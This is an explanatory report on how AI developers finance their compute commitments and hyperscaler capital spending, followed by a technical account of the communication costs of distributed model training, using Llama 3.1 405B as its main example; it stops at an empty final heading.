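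Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed contracts far larger than their current budgets. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments came to $900.9 billion in November 2026, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The stated total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). By the end of 2025, OpenAI had promised cloud providers an estimated $665 billion over the years to 2030. Its projected compute bill also grew from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute.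 July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

### Who buys the chips

Developers rent much of this capacity, so another company usually pays for the chips and buildings before receiving any rent. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the largest data centres (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle). Their capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, has grown faster each year since 2023. The figures below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, and those from 2027 on are forecasts by financial analysts.

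| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $1.1 trillion | +42% |
| 2028 (forecast) | about $1.2 trillion | +9% |
| 2029 (forecast) | about $1.1 trillion | −8% |
| 2030 (forecast) | about $1.2 trillion | +9% |

The forecast plateau after 2027 is weak evidence of a slowdown, because analysts' earlier forecasts have been far too low. Between January and July 2026, their consensus forecast for 2026 AI capex rose from about $485 billion to $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

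A better reason to expect slower growth is that hyperscalers are running out of their own money to invest. Epoch AI compared their capex with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capex grew about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. On these trends, capex overtakes cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Changing the starting point of the trend moves that date by about a quarter in either direction, and adjusting for seasonal variation delays it by about a quarter. The date also varies widely between companies. Oracle's capex had already overtaken its cash flow by June 2026 and Amazon's was about to, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028.

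After that point, companies need savings or outside money to cover any capex above their cash flow. If capex and cash flow were equal at about $780 billion a year and both trends continued, the gap would be about $370 billion a year after one year and $1.1 trillion a year after two. Companies have already started to raise money. The Decoder reports that Alphabet sold $85 billion of shares and Amazon issued bonds, and FactSet (2026) also points to large leases as a source of finance. All five hyperscalers are still profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life.

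### How lenders came to finance Anthropic

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic to test whether outside money is available. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing the programme.

In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys more than a gigawatt of Google TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover money from the machines, and Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, has promised to cover much of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion doesn't have this protection and pays 8.5% interest, while the largest protected portion pays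 5.75%. Broadcom's guarantee is worth at most the difference of 2.75 percentage points, because the protected investors are also repaid first.

Similar arrangements pay for the buildings. Five projects borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for Fluidstack, a data centre operator that rents it on to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

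There is good evidence that lenders are willing, since they committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. The evidence is weaker on how far this method of financing can grow. Broadcom and its partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts of similar deployments through 2028, which would take about $690 billion of debt at the same cost per gigawatt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as in the first deal, it would be liable for about $600 billion. It would also have to pay when demand for AI was weak and its own sales were suffering.

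### Can revenue keep up?

Revenue has so far grown at least as fast as the cost of compute. Epoch AI compared the two developers' revenue growth since each passed $1 billion of annualised revenue, and found that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year (sevenfold since July 2025) and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. Anthropic's quarterly growth then slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.7-fold a year, slightly more than the fourfold growth of its compute spending.

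Customers also seem to want more than developers can supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even with record capital spending, the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Anthropic's use of expensive short-term compute supports this. Without a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, the company's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million would have been an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

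Investors have also provided large reserves. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it raised another $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI held more than $73 billion in March and expected a cash outflow of $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027.

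Sceptics point out that the fixed bills have to be paid from income that isn't guaranteed. Anthropic warned investors that customers pay mainly for what they use and that long-term contracts don't cover much of its revenue (Rubio-Licht, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, 2026). Its annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). If revenue stayed at that level, paying the $70.7 billion due within a year would leave about $10 billion for everything else. The commitments due between then and the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. To keep compute at 57% of revenue, its average in the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic would need revenue of about $205 billion a year, 2.5 times the October level.

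That is achievable judging by recent growth, since annualised revenue rose from about $47 billion to $81 billion between May and October, but growth would have to continue while competition lowers prices. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

More customers also mean more inference, so only the revenue left after the cost of serving them can pay for research. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had 39% of its revenue left after that cost, according to 龙. This gave it $2.2 billion to put towards $8.6 billion of research and development.

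Some of the other evidence for a bubble now looks weaker. *AI Capex Arms Race* put direct AI revenue at about 15% of AI capex and cited an estimate that the industry needed to earn $600 billion a year but earned only $50 billion to $100 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue alone is now within that range. Comparing a year's revenue with the same year's capex was also somewhat unfair, because chips generate revenue for several years. The essay also warned that the rapidly falling cost of inference could make existing chips worthless before their owners had written them off. The premium Anthropic paid for compute at short notice suggests that, for now, a shortage of compute is the more common problem.

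The Information organised a panel on financing with executives at Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three companies that rent out AI chips. In its summary, it described capital as the main bottleneck and cited a projection of 156 gigawatts of data centre demand by 2030, which would require nearly $7 trillion. The three companies have to finance their chips without a hyperscaler's cash flow, so money may limit them long before it limits Google or Microsoft.

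### How long can this last?

Spending on the final training run still has plenty of room to grow. A $1 billion run costs about 2.5% of the nearly $40 billion a year that Anthropic now spends on compute. If the cost of the largest runs keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, it will reach $10 billion around the middle of 2029. Either company could pay that out of a budget only slightly larger than today's by spending less on experiments and inference.

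Developers' total compute budgets will hit a limit sooner, and will have to grow much more slowly by about 2028 unless hyperscalers' capex again far exceeds forecasts. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach an annual rate of $160 billion by late 2027 and $640 billion by late 2028. The latter is more than half of what analysts expect all the hyperscalers to invest in 2028, and Anthropic has several large competitors. Its contracts suggest slower growth, since the $70.7 billion due over the coming year is less than twice its current rate of spending, though it could sign more.

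A shortage of money would probably affect training before inference. Serving users brings in more than it costs, so a developer under financial pressure has good reason to move chips from research to serving paying customers.

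## Why do the processors have to exchange so much data?

When a model is too large for one chip's memory, engineers split it across many chips, and each chip then needs results that other chips have computed. Llama 3.1 405B is a good example because Meta has published in detail how it divided the training among 16,384 H100s.

### What has to fit in memory

Most developers train with Adam or a close relative of it. Adam is an optimiser, a procedure that turns gradients into updates. For each parameter, it keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted the memory this takes per parameter:

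- 2 bytes for the parameter as a 16-bit number, for use in the forward and backward passes
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the parameter, because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number
- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages, in 32 bits each

The total is 16 bytes per parameter, eight times the size of the 16-bit parameter itself. For Llama 3.1 405B, that comes to about 6.5 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so this data alone would fill 81 of them.

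Training also has to keep the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, until the backward pass has used them. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that a GPT-2-like model stores about 12 × width numbers per token in every layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and was trained mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens. By this rough formula, a single sequence produces about 400 gigabytes of activations. Engineers can avoid storing most of them by recomputing them during the backward pass, but this adds about a third to the computation.

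### Data parallelism and the all-reduce

The simplest way to use many chips is data parallelism. Each chip holds a copy of the model and processes different sequences from the batch, so each computes different gradients. If each chip applied only its own gradients, the copies would diverge. So once per update, the chips add up their gradients and all apply the same result. This kind of exchange, which leaves every chip with the sum of all the chips' values, is called an all-reduce.

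In the simplest scheme, every chip sends all its gradients to every other chip. If each of N chips has M bytes of gradients, each chip receives (N − 1) × M bytes. With 128 chips, that is 127 times the size of its own gradients.

A ring all-reduce needs far less communication. With four chips, A sends only to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A. Each chip splits its gradients into the same four chunks. The table lists the chunks each chip receives and, in brackets, the chips whose gradients each chunk already includes.

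| Step | A receives | B receives | C receives | D receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chunk 4 (D) | chunk 1 (A) | chunk 2 (B) | chunk 3 (C) |
| 2 | chunk 3 (C+D) | chunk 4 (D+A) | chunk 1 (A+B) | chunk 2 (B+C) |
| 3 | chunk 2 (B+C+D) | chunk 3 (C+D+A) | chunk 4 (D+A+B) | chunk 1 (A+B+C) |
| 4 | chunk 1 (all) | chunk 2 (all) | chunk 3 (all) | chunk 4 (all) |
| 5 | chunk 4 (all) | chunk 1 (all) | chunk 2 (all) | chunk 3 (all) |
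| 6 | chunk 3 (all) | chunk 4 (all) | chunk 1 (all) | chunk 2 (all) |

In the first three steps, called a reduce-scatter, each chip adds its own values to the chunk it has just received and passes on the result in the next step. After step 3, A has the complete sum for chunk 2, B for chunk 3, C for chunk 4 and D for chunk 1. In the last three steps, called an all-gather, the chips pass the finished chunks around the ring until every chip has all four.

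With N chips, each half takes N − 1 steps, and in every step a chip receives one chunk of M/N bytes:

data received per chip = 2 × (N − 1) × M/N = 2(N − 1)/N × M

This is 1.5 × M for four chips and 1.98 × M for 128, and it never reaches 2 × M, so adding chips hardly changes how much data each one receives. But it does add steps, each with a fixed delay, and a ring of 128 chips takes 254 steps. When the amount of data is small, these delays matter more than the volume. Avesani and colleagues explain that software then often arranges the chips in a tree, which takes only about 2 × log₂(N) steps, or 14 for 128 chips.

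### Sharding

Plain data parallelism wastes memory, because every chip stores the same optimiser state and carries out the same update. Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced ZeRO, which shards this state, meaning that each chip stores a different part of it. Many developers use a version called fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). The table applies ZeRO's three stages to Llama 3.1 405B on 128 chips, excluding activations. The optimiser state includes the 32-bit copy of the parameters.

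| What the chips shard | Memory per chip | Data exchanged, relative to no sharding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,480 GB | 1 |
| Optimiser state | 1,660 GB | 1 |
| Optimiser state and gradients | 850 GB | 1 |
| Optimiser state, gradients and parameters | 51 GB | 1.5 |

The first two stages add no traffic. Each chip updates only its own 128th of the parameters, so it needs the summed gradients only for that part, and a reduce-scatter delivers them. An all-gather then sends the updated parameters to every chip. Together, the two exchanges move as much data as one all-reduce. Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, concludes that sharding the gradients halves the traffic, but doesn't count the all-gather.

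Sharding the parameters as well requires more communication. The chips have to gather each layer's parameters just before using them, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, and discard them after each use. That makes three exchanges instead of two: two all-gathers and a reduce-scatter.

### Why dividing the data is not enough

With full sharding and enough chips, even a huge model fits in memory, so engineers do not have to split the model's computation for memory reasons alone. The remaining problem is the time the processors take to exchange data.

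Meta's batches contained 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 16.8 million tokens. Nvidia gives the computation for one such sequence as 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in the instructions for one of its training benchmarks. (The rule of six gives 2.0 × 10¹⁶ because it leaves out attention.) With the batch divided among 16,384 chips, each chip handled the equivalent of an eighth of a sequence, or 2.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that each chip averaged 400 teraFLOP/s, including time spent waiting, so an update took about 6.8 seconds. To avoid slowing training, the chips have to exchange data during those 6.8 seconds, while they are doing arithmetic.

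Suppose that every chip had enough memory for a full copy of the model. Each chip would receive 1,620 gigabytes in the reduce-scatter of the gradients, which Meta exchanged as 32-bit numbers because adding up many small values in 16 bits loses precision. It would receive another 810 gigabytes in the all-gather of the updated 16-bit parameters. Each chip's network link carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second, so even at full speed the exchange would take 49 seconds, seven times as long as the whole update took in practice. With full sharding, it would take 65 seconds.

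Adding more chips would not help, because each would have less arithmetic to do but would receive just as much data. Larger batches would help, because the chips exchange gradients only once per update, regardless of how much text they have processed. But beyond a certain size, larger batches do little to speed up learning. The batch size also limits the number of chips, since a batch of 2,048 sequences can give a whole sequence to at most 2,048 chips.

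### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism avoids this limit by splitting the matrices within each layer across several chips, which work on the same sequence. In a typical part of a layer, the network multiplies a token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. With eight chips, each holds an eighth of the columns of the first matrix and the matching eighth of the rows of the second. Each chip can do both multiplications without data from the others, but its result contains only an eighth of the terms in each sum, so an all-reduce adds up the eight partial results.

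A transformer layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and each needs one all-reduce in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. For one sequence, the partial results take up 8,192 × 16,384 × 2 bytes, or 268 megabytes. By the ring formula, each of eight chips receives 470 megabytes per all-reduce, or 1.9 gigabytes over the layer's four all-reduces.

These exchanges are hard to overlap with computation, because the next part of the layer needs the finished sum before it can start. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these tensor-parallel exchanges accounted for more than 99% of the data that processors exchanged while training models with 39 to 145 billion parameters.

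### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. One chip or group of chips computes the first few layers and sends the activations to the next group, which computes the next few. In the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. Each transfer involves only two neighbours, so pipeline parallelism exchanges relatively little data. Its main drawback is that chips sit idle some of the time.

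At the start of a batch, the last stage of the pipeline has nothing to do until the first sequence has passed through all the others. At the end of the batch, the early stages run out of work in the same way. With p stages and m sequences, each stage works for m turns and stands idle for p − 1:

idle time ÷ working time = (p − 1)/m

Engineers call these gaps bubbles. Meta used 16 stages and sent 16 sequences through each copy of the model per update. By this formula, the chips would have been idle for 15 out of 31 turns, or almost half the time.

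Meta shortened the bubbles by giving each stage eight layers spaced 16 apart instead of eight consecutive ones. The first stage, for example, holds layer 1, layer 17 and so on. The first sequence then reaches the last stage after passing through 15 single layers instead of 15 blocks of eight, which makes the bubble eight times shorter. The formula now gives 15/(16 × 8), or 12%. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figure for the real run, falling to 5% when each copy had 32 sequences to process. But activations have to travel between chips eight times as often.

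The pipeline influenced the design of the model. The first and last stages have extra work: the first turns tokens into vectors, and the last computes probabilities for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. To even out the load, Meta removed one layer from each of these stages, which is why the model has 126 layers and not 128.

### Expert parallelism

Expert parallelism places the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, called experts, on different chips. In each expert layer, a small network called a router selects the experts for each token. The token's vector then travels to the chips that hold those experts, and the results travel back. Llama 3.1 405B is not a mixture-of-experts model, so its training did not use expert parallelism.

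This exchange is called an all-to-all because any chip may have to send tokens to any other. Li and colleagues count four all-to-alls per expert layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, a token's vector would be 33 kilobytes, and the chips would have to send it once for each selected expert.

Engineers can calculate the traffic of the other three methods before training starts, but with expert parallelism it depends on the text. If many tokens need the same expert, the chip that holds it receives more data and more work, while the other chips wait. Training pushes the router to spread tokens evenly. When Li and colleagues trained a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, the differences in traffic between pairs of chips shrank over the first 500 updates.

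### How Meta combined the methods

Meta's main layout divides each copy of the model among 128 chips, using eight-way tensor parallelism and 16 pipeline stages. With 128 copies, the total is 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. Each chip holds about 3.2 billion parameters and exchanges gradients only with the 127 chips that hold the same parameters in the other copies.

This reduces the gradient exchange from 49 seconds to 0.38. A chip receives 12.6 gigabytes of gradients and 6.3 gigabytes of updated parameters, a total of 18.8 gigabytes instead of 2,430. Most of this transfer can happen while the chips are computing. The backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first, so the chips can send them while still working on earlier layers. They can also start the next forward pass before all the updated parameters have arrived.

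The table shows how much data each chip receives per update, assuming for the pipeline that each of the eight chips in a stage transfers an eighth of the activations.

| Method | What the chips exchange | How often | Data per chip | Time at full link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor, 8-way | Partial results | 4 times per layer and sequence, 512 times in all | 240 GB | 0.5 s (links within a server) |
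| Pipeline, 16-way | Activations and their gradients | Between consecutive layers | 9 GB | 0.2 s (network) |
| Data, 128-way | Parameter gradients and updated parameters | Once | 19 GB | 0.4 s (network) |

Tensor parallelism accounts for about 90% of the traffic, less than the 99% that Li and colleagues found. Part of the difference comes from their set-up. They recomputed activations, which adds two all-reduces per layer, and exchanged gradients as 16-bit numbers. Most of their experiments also used only two copies of the model. With two copies, each chip receives about half as much gradient data as with 128, according to the ring formula.

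The layout also fits in each chip's memory. A chip's parameters take up 6.3 gigabytes and its 32-bit gradients 12.7. Sharding the optimiser state among the 128 copies reduces the amount each chip stores from 38 gigabytes to 0.3. By the rough formula above, the activations of 16 sequences add about 51 gigabytes per chip, for a total of around 70 of the 80 gigabytes available. This is consistent with *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which reports that Meta could train on 8,192-token sequences without recomputing activations.

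Chu and colleagues also considered a simpler layout, with eight-way tensor parallelism and full sharding but no pipeline. Each group of eight chips would process one sequence of 8,192 tokens per update. In the forward pass, a chip would do 2 FLOP per token with each 2-byte parameter it received, or 8,192 FLOP per byte. At peak speed, an H100 can do about 19,800 FLOP in the time its network link takes to deliver a byte, so the parameters would arrive at less than half the speed needed to keep the chip busy. Each chip would receive 405 gigabytes per update, which would take 8.1 seconds, longer than the whole update took with the pipeline.

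Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a more general reason for combining methods. Each method's traffic grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts into which it divides the work, while the number of chips is the product of those numbers. Meta could therefore use 16,384 chips without any one method dividing the work more than 128 ways. Other developers have also combined methods. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, used tensor, pipeline and data parallelism to run training steps for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs. Falcon-180B was trained on 4,096 GPUs as 64 copies, each with eight pipeline stages and eight-way tensor parallelism.

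Late in training, Meta changed the layout to teach the model to handle long texts. It increased the sequence length to 131,072 tokens but kept the same number of tokens per batch, which left only 128 sequences in each batch. With 128 copies of the model, each copy would have had a single sequence, and the pipeline would have been almost empty. Meta therefore reduced the number of copies to eight and divided each sequence among 16 groups of chips. In this method, called context parallelism, the groups exchange the data that attention needs from other parts of the text.

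### Fast links and slow links

In Meta's cluster, eight H100s share a server and communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection. NVLink is rated at 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, nine times the speed of each chip's network link.

This is why Meta kept tensor parallelism within the server. Its 240 gigabytes would take 4.8 seconds to transfer over the network instead of 0.5. Since the chips have to wait for this data, each update would take about 60% longer. In a more extreme case in 2019, Rajbhandari and colleagues split the matrices of a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, and their GPUs ran at less than 5% of peak speed.

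Each transfer has a start-up delay, which is another reason, besides bandwidth, to keep frequent exchanges between nearby processors. The delay takes up a larger share of the time when a transfer is small. Li and colleagues found that, on GPUs of the H100's generation, a transfer between two chips in the same server had to be about 128 megabytes to reach full speed. Dividing the work more finely makes the transfers smaller, so even the fast links become less efficient.

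The bandwidth available between servers also depends on how far apart they are. Meta's racks hold two servers each, and 192 racks form a pod of 3,072 chips. All the chips in a pod can use their network links at full speed at the same time, but the network between pods has only a seventh of that capacity. If every chip sent data to another pod at once, each would get about 7 gigabytes per second.

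A copy of the model occupies 16 servers, so a pod has room for 24 complete copies, and tensor and pipeline traffic can stay within the pod. Only data-parallel traffic has to cross between pods, and it tolerates a slow connection best because the chips can exchange gradients while they compute. A ring can also pass through all the copies in one pod before it enters the next, so that few of its links cross between pods.

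Newer hardware extends the fast links beyond a single server. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 uses NVLink to connect 72 chips in a rack. Engineers can use the larger group for wider tensor parallelism or for expert parallelism, whose all-to-all exchanges would otherwise use the slower network. More memory per chip also helps, because engineers don't have to split the model into as many pieces. In small experiments on about 2,000 GPUs, training ran roughly 10% faster when Chu and colleagues split each layer among four chips instead of eight.

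## How much computing time is lost to communication in practice?

Large training runs have used between about 20% and 55% of their chips' peak speed. Waiting for data from other chips explains only part of the gap.

The usual measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines for one chip. For a whole cluster it becomes:

utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

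During training, Llama 3.1 405B processed about 2.5 million tokens a second, using 2.65 × 10¹² FLOP per token. Its 16,384 H100s could have done 1.62 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, so utilisation was about 40%.

The formula counts only the arithmetic that the model needs, so recomputing activations to save memory lowers a chip's utilisation even though the chip is busy. The choice of peak speed also matters, because chips have a higher peak in 8-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) divides by the 16-bit peak even for runs that use 8-bit arithmetic, so its percentages for those runs are higher than they would be with the 8-bit peak.

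### Strong and weak scaling

In strong scaling, engineers run the same job on more chips. Suppose 1,000 chips need 10 seconds per update, nine for arithmetic and one for waiting for communication. With 8,000 chips and the same batch size, the arithmetic takes 1.1 seconds. If the wait is still one second, each update takes 2.1 seconds. Eight times as many chips make training only 4.7 times faster, an efficiency of 59%.

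In weak scaling, the job grows with the number of chips. If the 8,000 chips process a batch eight times larger, each chip still does nine seconds of arithmetic. Even if the wait doubles to two seconds, they do eight times the work in 11 seconds instead of 10, so efficiency is 91%.

Weak scaling gives higher efficiency, but a developer who wants to finish a given run sooner usually needs strong scaling, because larger batches eventually stop speeding up learning. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that going from 280 to 420 servers with the same batch size reduced the time per update from 60.1 to 44.4 seconds. Training was 35% faster with 50% more servers, an efficiency of 90%.

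### The published record

Earlier results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2021, Narayanan and colleagues tested weak scaling with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software. Utilisation rose from 44% for their smallest model to 52% for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s, because chips multiply large matrices more efficiently than small ones. They counted recomputation as useful work, which gives about eight FLOP per parameter per token instead of six, so their 52% is roughly 39% by today's definition.

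They also tested strong scaling on a model with 175 billion parameters. With tensor and pipeline parallelism, going from 384 to 1,536 GPUs reduced the speed per GPU by only 8%. With full sharding alone, going from 768 to 1,536 GPUs halved the speed per GPU, so the estimated training time stayed at 74 days.

*MegaScale* (2024) reports that ByteDance reached 55.2% utilisation with a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs, down from 59.1% on a smaller cluster with the same batch size. In the same year, Meta reported 43% for Llama 3.1 405B on about 8,000 H100s and 41% on about 16,000. Pipeline bubbles can explain Meta's whole drop. On the larger cluster, each copy of the model processed half as many sequences per update. By the bubble formula, this raised idle time from 6% to 12% of working time, which would lower utilisation from 43% to 40.8%.

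In *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), bubbles also reduced utilisation for a 352-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from 32.5% to 27.9% as ByteDance added GPUs without enlarging the batch.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters. With a fixed batch of 16.8 million tokens, strong-scaling efficiency was around 80% at 4,096 GPUs. Each GPU processed about 723 tokens a second, which by the rule of six is about 300 teraFLOP/s, or 31% of the 16-bit peak of an Nvidia GH200.

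The Apertus engineers found that scaling suffered even where bandwidth was sufficient, because the software made many small exchanges and each had a fixed delay. For example, if 1,000 exchanges each take a millisecond to start, the delays add up to a second however fast the links are. The engineers combined the small gradient exchanges into fewer, larger ones. They also fixed a fault that left short control messages stuck behind other traffic when the network was congested.

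*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published test, in which Meta ran a model with several trillion parameters on about 98,000 H100s in four data centre buildings. Each GPU did about 450 teraFLOP/s when there were no failures. That is about 45% of the H100's 16-bit peak, but it is not comparable with Llama 3's 41% if some of the arithmetic was in 8-bit.

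| Model | Published | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM test, 1 trillion parameters | 2021 | 3,072 A100s | 52% (about 39% without recomputation) |
| ByteDance, 175 billion parameters | 2024 | 12,288 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 41% |
| Apertus 70B | 2026 | 4,096 GH200s | about 31% |
| Meta test, several trillion parameters | 2026 | about 98,000 H100s | about 45% of 16-bit peak |
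| Beam | 2026 | B300s | 21% |

Training can be fast even when utilisation is low. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilisation on Nvidia's B300, whose 16-bit peak is 2,250 teraFLOP/s. That is about 470 teraFLOP/s per chip, more than the 400 that Llama 3 achieved on H100s at twice the utilisation.

### How much of the loss is communication?

*I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2024) calls the network the primary bottleneck, on the grounds that large clusters use their accelerators at only 40 to 60% of capacity. But utilisation also falls for reasons unrelated to the network.

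In a rough breakdown of Llama 3's training, each update took 6.8 seconds, of which the arithmetic would have taken 2.7 at the chips' peak speed. Pipeline bubbles took about 0.7 seconds, and they would exist even with infinitely fast links. The tensor-parallel exchanges, which are hard to overlap with computation, needed at least 0.5 seconds. That leaves almost three seconds, over 40% of the total. Some of this was probably communication too, since links rarely run at their rated speed. But chips also fall short of peak speed when they wait for their own memory, when they do operations other than large matrix multiplications, and when heat or power limits slow them down. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that throughput varied by 1 to 2% over the day because the chips slowed in the midday heat.

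ByteDance's tests also suggest that communication is a substantial source of lost computing time, but not the main one. On 256 GPUs, overlapping communication with arithmetic raised utilisation by 6.2 percentage points. With this and every other improvement, utilisation was still only 65.3%.

### Diminishing returns from more chips

Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues measured the losses more systematically in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024). They trained Llama 2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on up to 2,048 H100s, with eight in each server. For each measurement, they ran 60 updates and discarded the first ten.

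In a weak-scaling test, each GPU processed two sequences of 4,096 tokens at a time to train a 7-billion-parameter model with full sharding. Up to 128 GPUs, the chips could do most of their communication while computing. From 128 to 2,048 GPUs, throughput per GPU fell by 37%, so 16 times as many chips did only about ten times the work. Power per GPU fell by just 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, because a waiting chip uses nearly as much power as a working one, so each token took about 50% more energy.

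The 37% loss applies when full sharding is used alone, which large developers avoid at that scale. When Fernandez and colleagues added tensor parallelism on 2,048 GPUs, throughput rose by 53%. That recovers nearly all of the loss, although tensor parallelism might also have raised throughput somewhat at 128 GPUs.

The strong-scaling results are worse. With a fixed batch of 32 sequences, utilisation fell from 40% on 16 GPUs to under 15% on 256, even with the best layout for each number of GPUs. Training was therefore less than six times faster on sixteen times as many GPUs.

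But the job was very small. On 256 GPUs, each chip had an eighth of a sequence per update. That is the same share as in Llama 3's training, but Llama 3.1 405B has 58 times as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter model tested here, and its sequences were twice as long. An H100 at peak speed would finish its share of the smaller model's work in about 0.02 seconds, which leaves almost no time to exchange data while the chip is computing. The study's larger strong-scaling tests, which used models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on 512 to 2,048 GPUs, are more realistic, and utilisation still fell by more than 30%.

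Faster chips lose a larger share of their time to communication unless the links between them improve as much. Between the A100 and the H100, peak 16-bit speed more than tripled, but NVLink's bandwidth rose by only half. On the same training job, with the best layout for each chip, utilisation fell from 60% to 41%, though the H100 was still about 2.2 times faster.

### What overlapping costs

Gradient exchanges are easy to overlap with arithmetic. To overlap tensor-parallel exchanges as well, the software has to split each matrix multiplication into chunks and send one chunk's results while computing the next.

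When chips send each chunk of results while computing the next, the last chunk's transfer has no arithmetic to overlap with, so the chips must wait for it. Smaller chunks shorten this wait, but chips are less efficient at small multiplications. *CommFuse* (Karim, Wen and colleagues, 2026) changes the order of the work instead. When several chips add up partial results and each keeps one part of the sum, every chip first computes the parts that the others need and leaves its own until last, so no transfer follows the final piece of arithmetic.

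Even when perfectly timed, overlapping communication with computation slows the computation, because the two share a chip's memory bandwidth, processing units and power. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning*, trained models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Simultaneous communication slowed computation by 18.9% on average and 40% at most. Running the two in sequence was still slower overall, by 10.2% on average and up to 26.6%.

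Suppose an update needs ten seconds of arithmetic and three seconds of communication. Doing one after the other takes 13 seconds, while overlapping them perfectly would take ten. With the average slowdown, overlapping them takes 11.9 seconds, which saves 1.1 seconds, or about a third of the three seconds that could be saved in theory.

Overlap also raised power consumption in some configurations. When Lee and colleagues imposed strict power limits, execution time rose by up to 107%. A data centre short of electricity might therefore gain less from overlap. Each of these tests ran within a single server, so they don't measure the effect when data also crosses a network.

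### One slow chip

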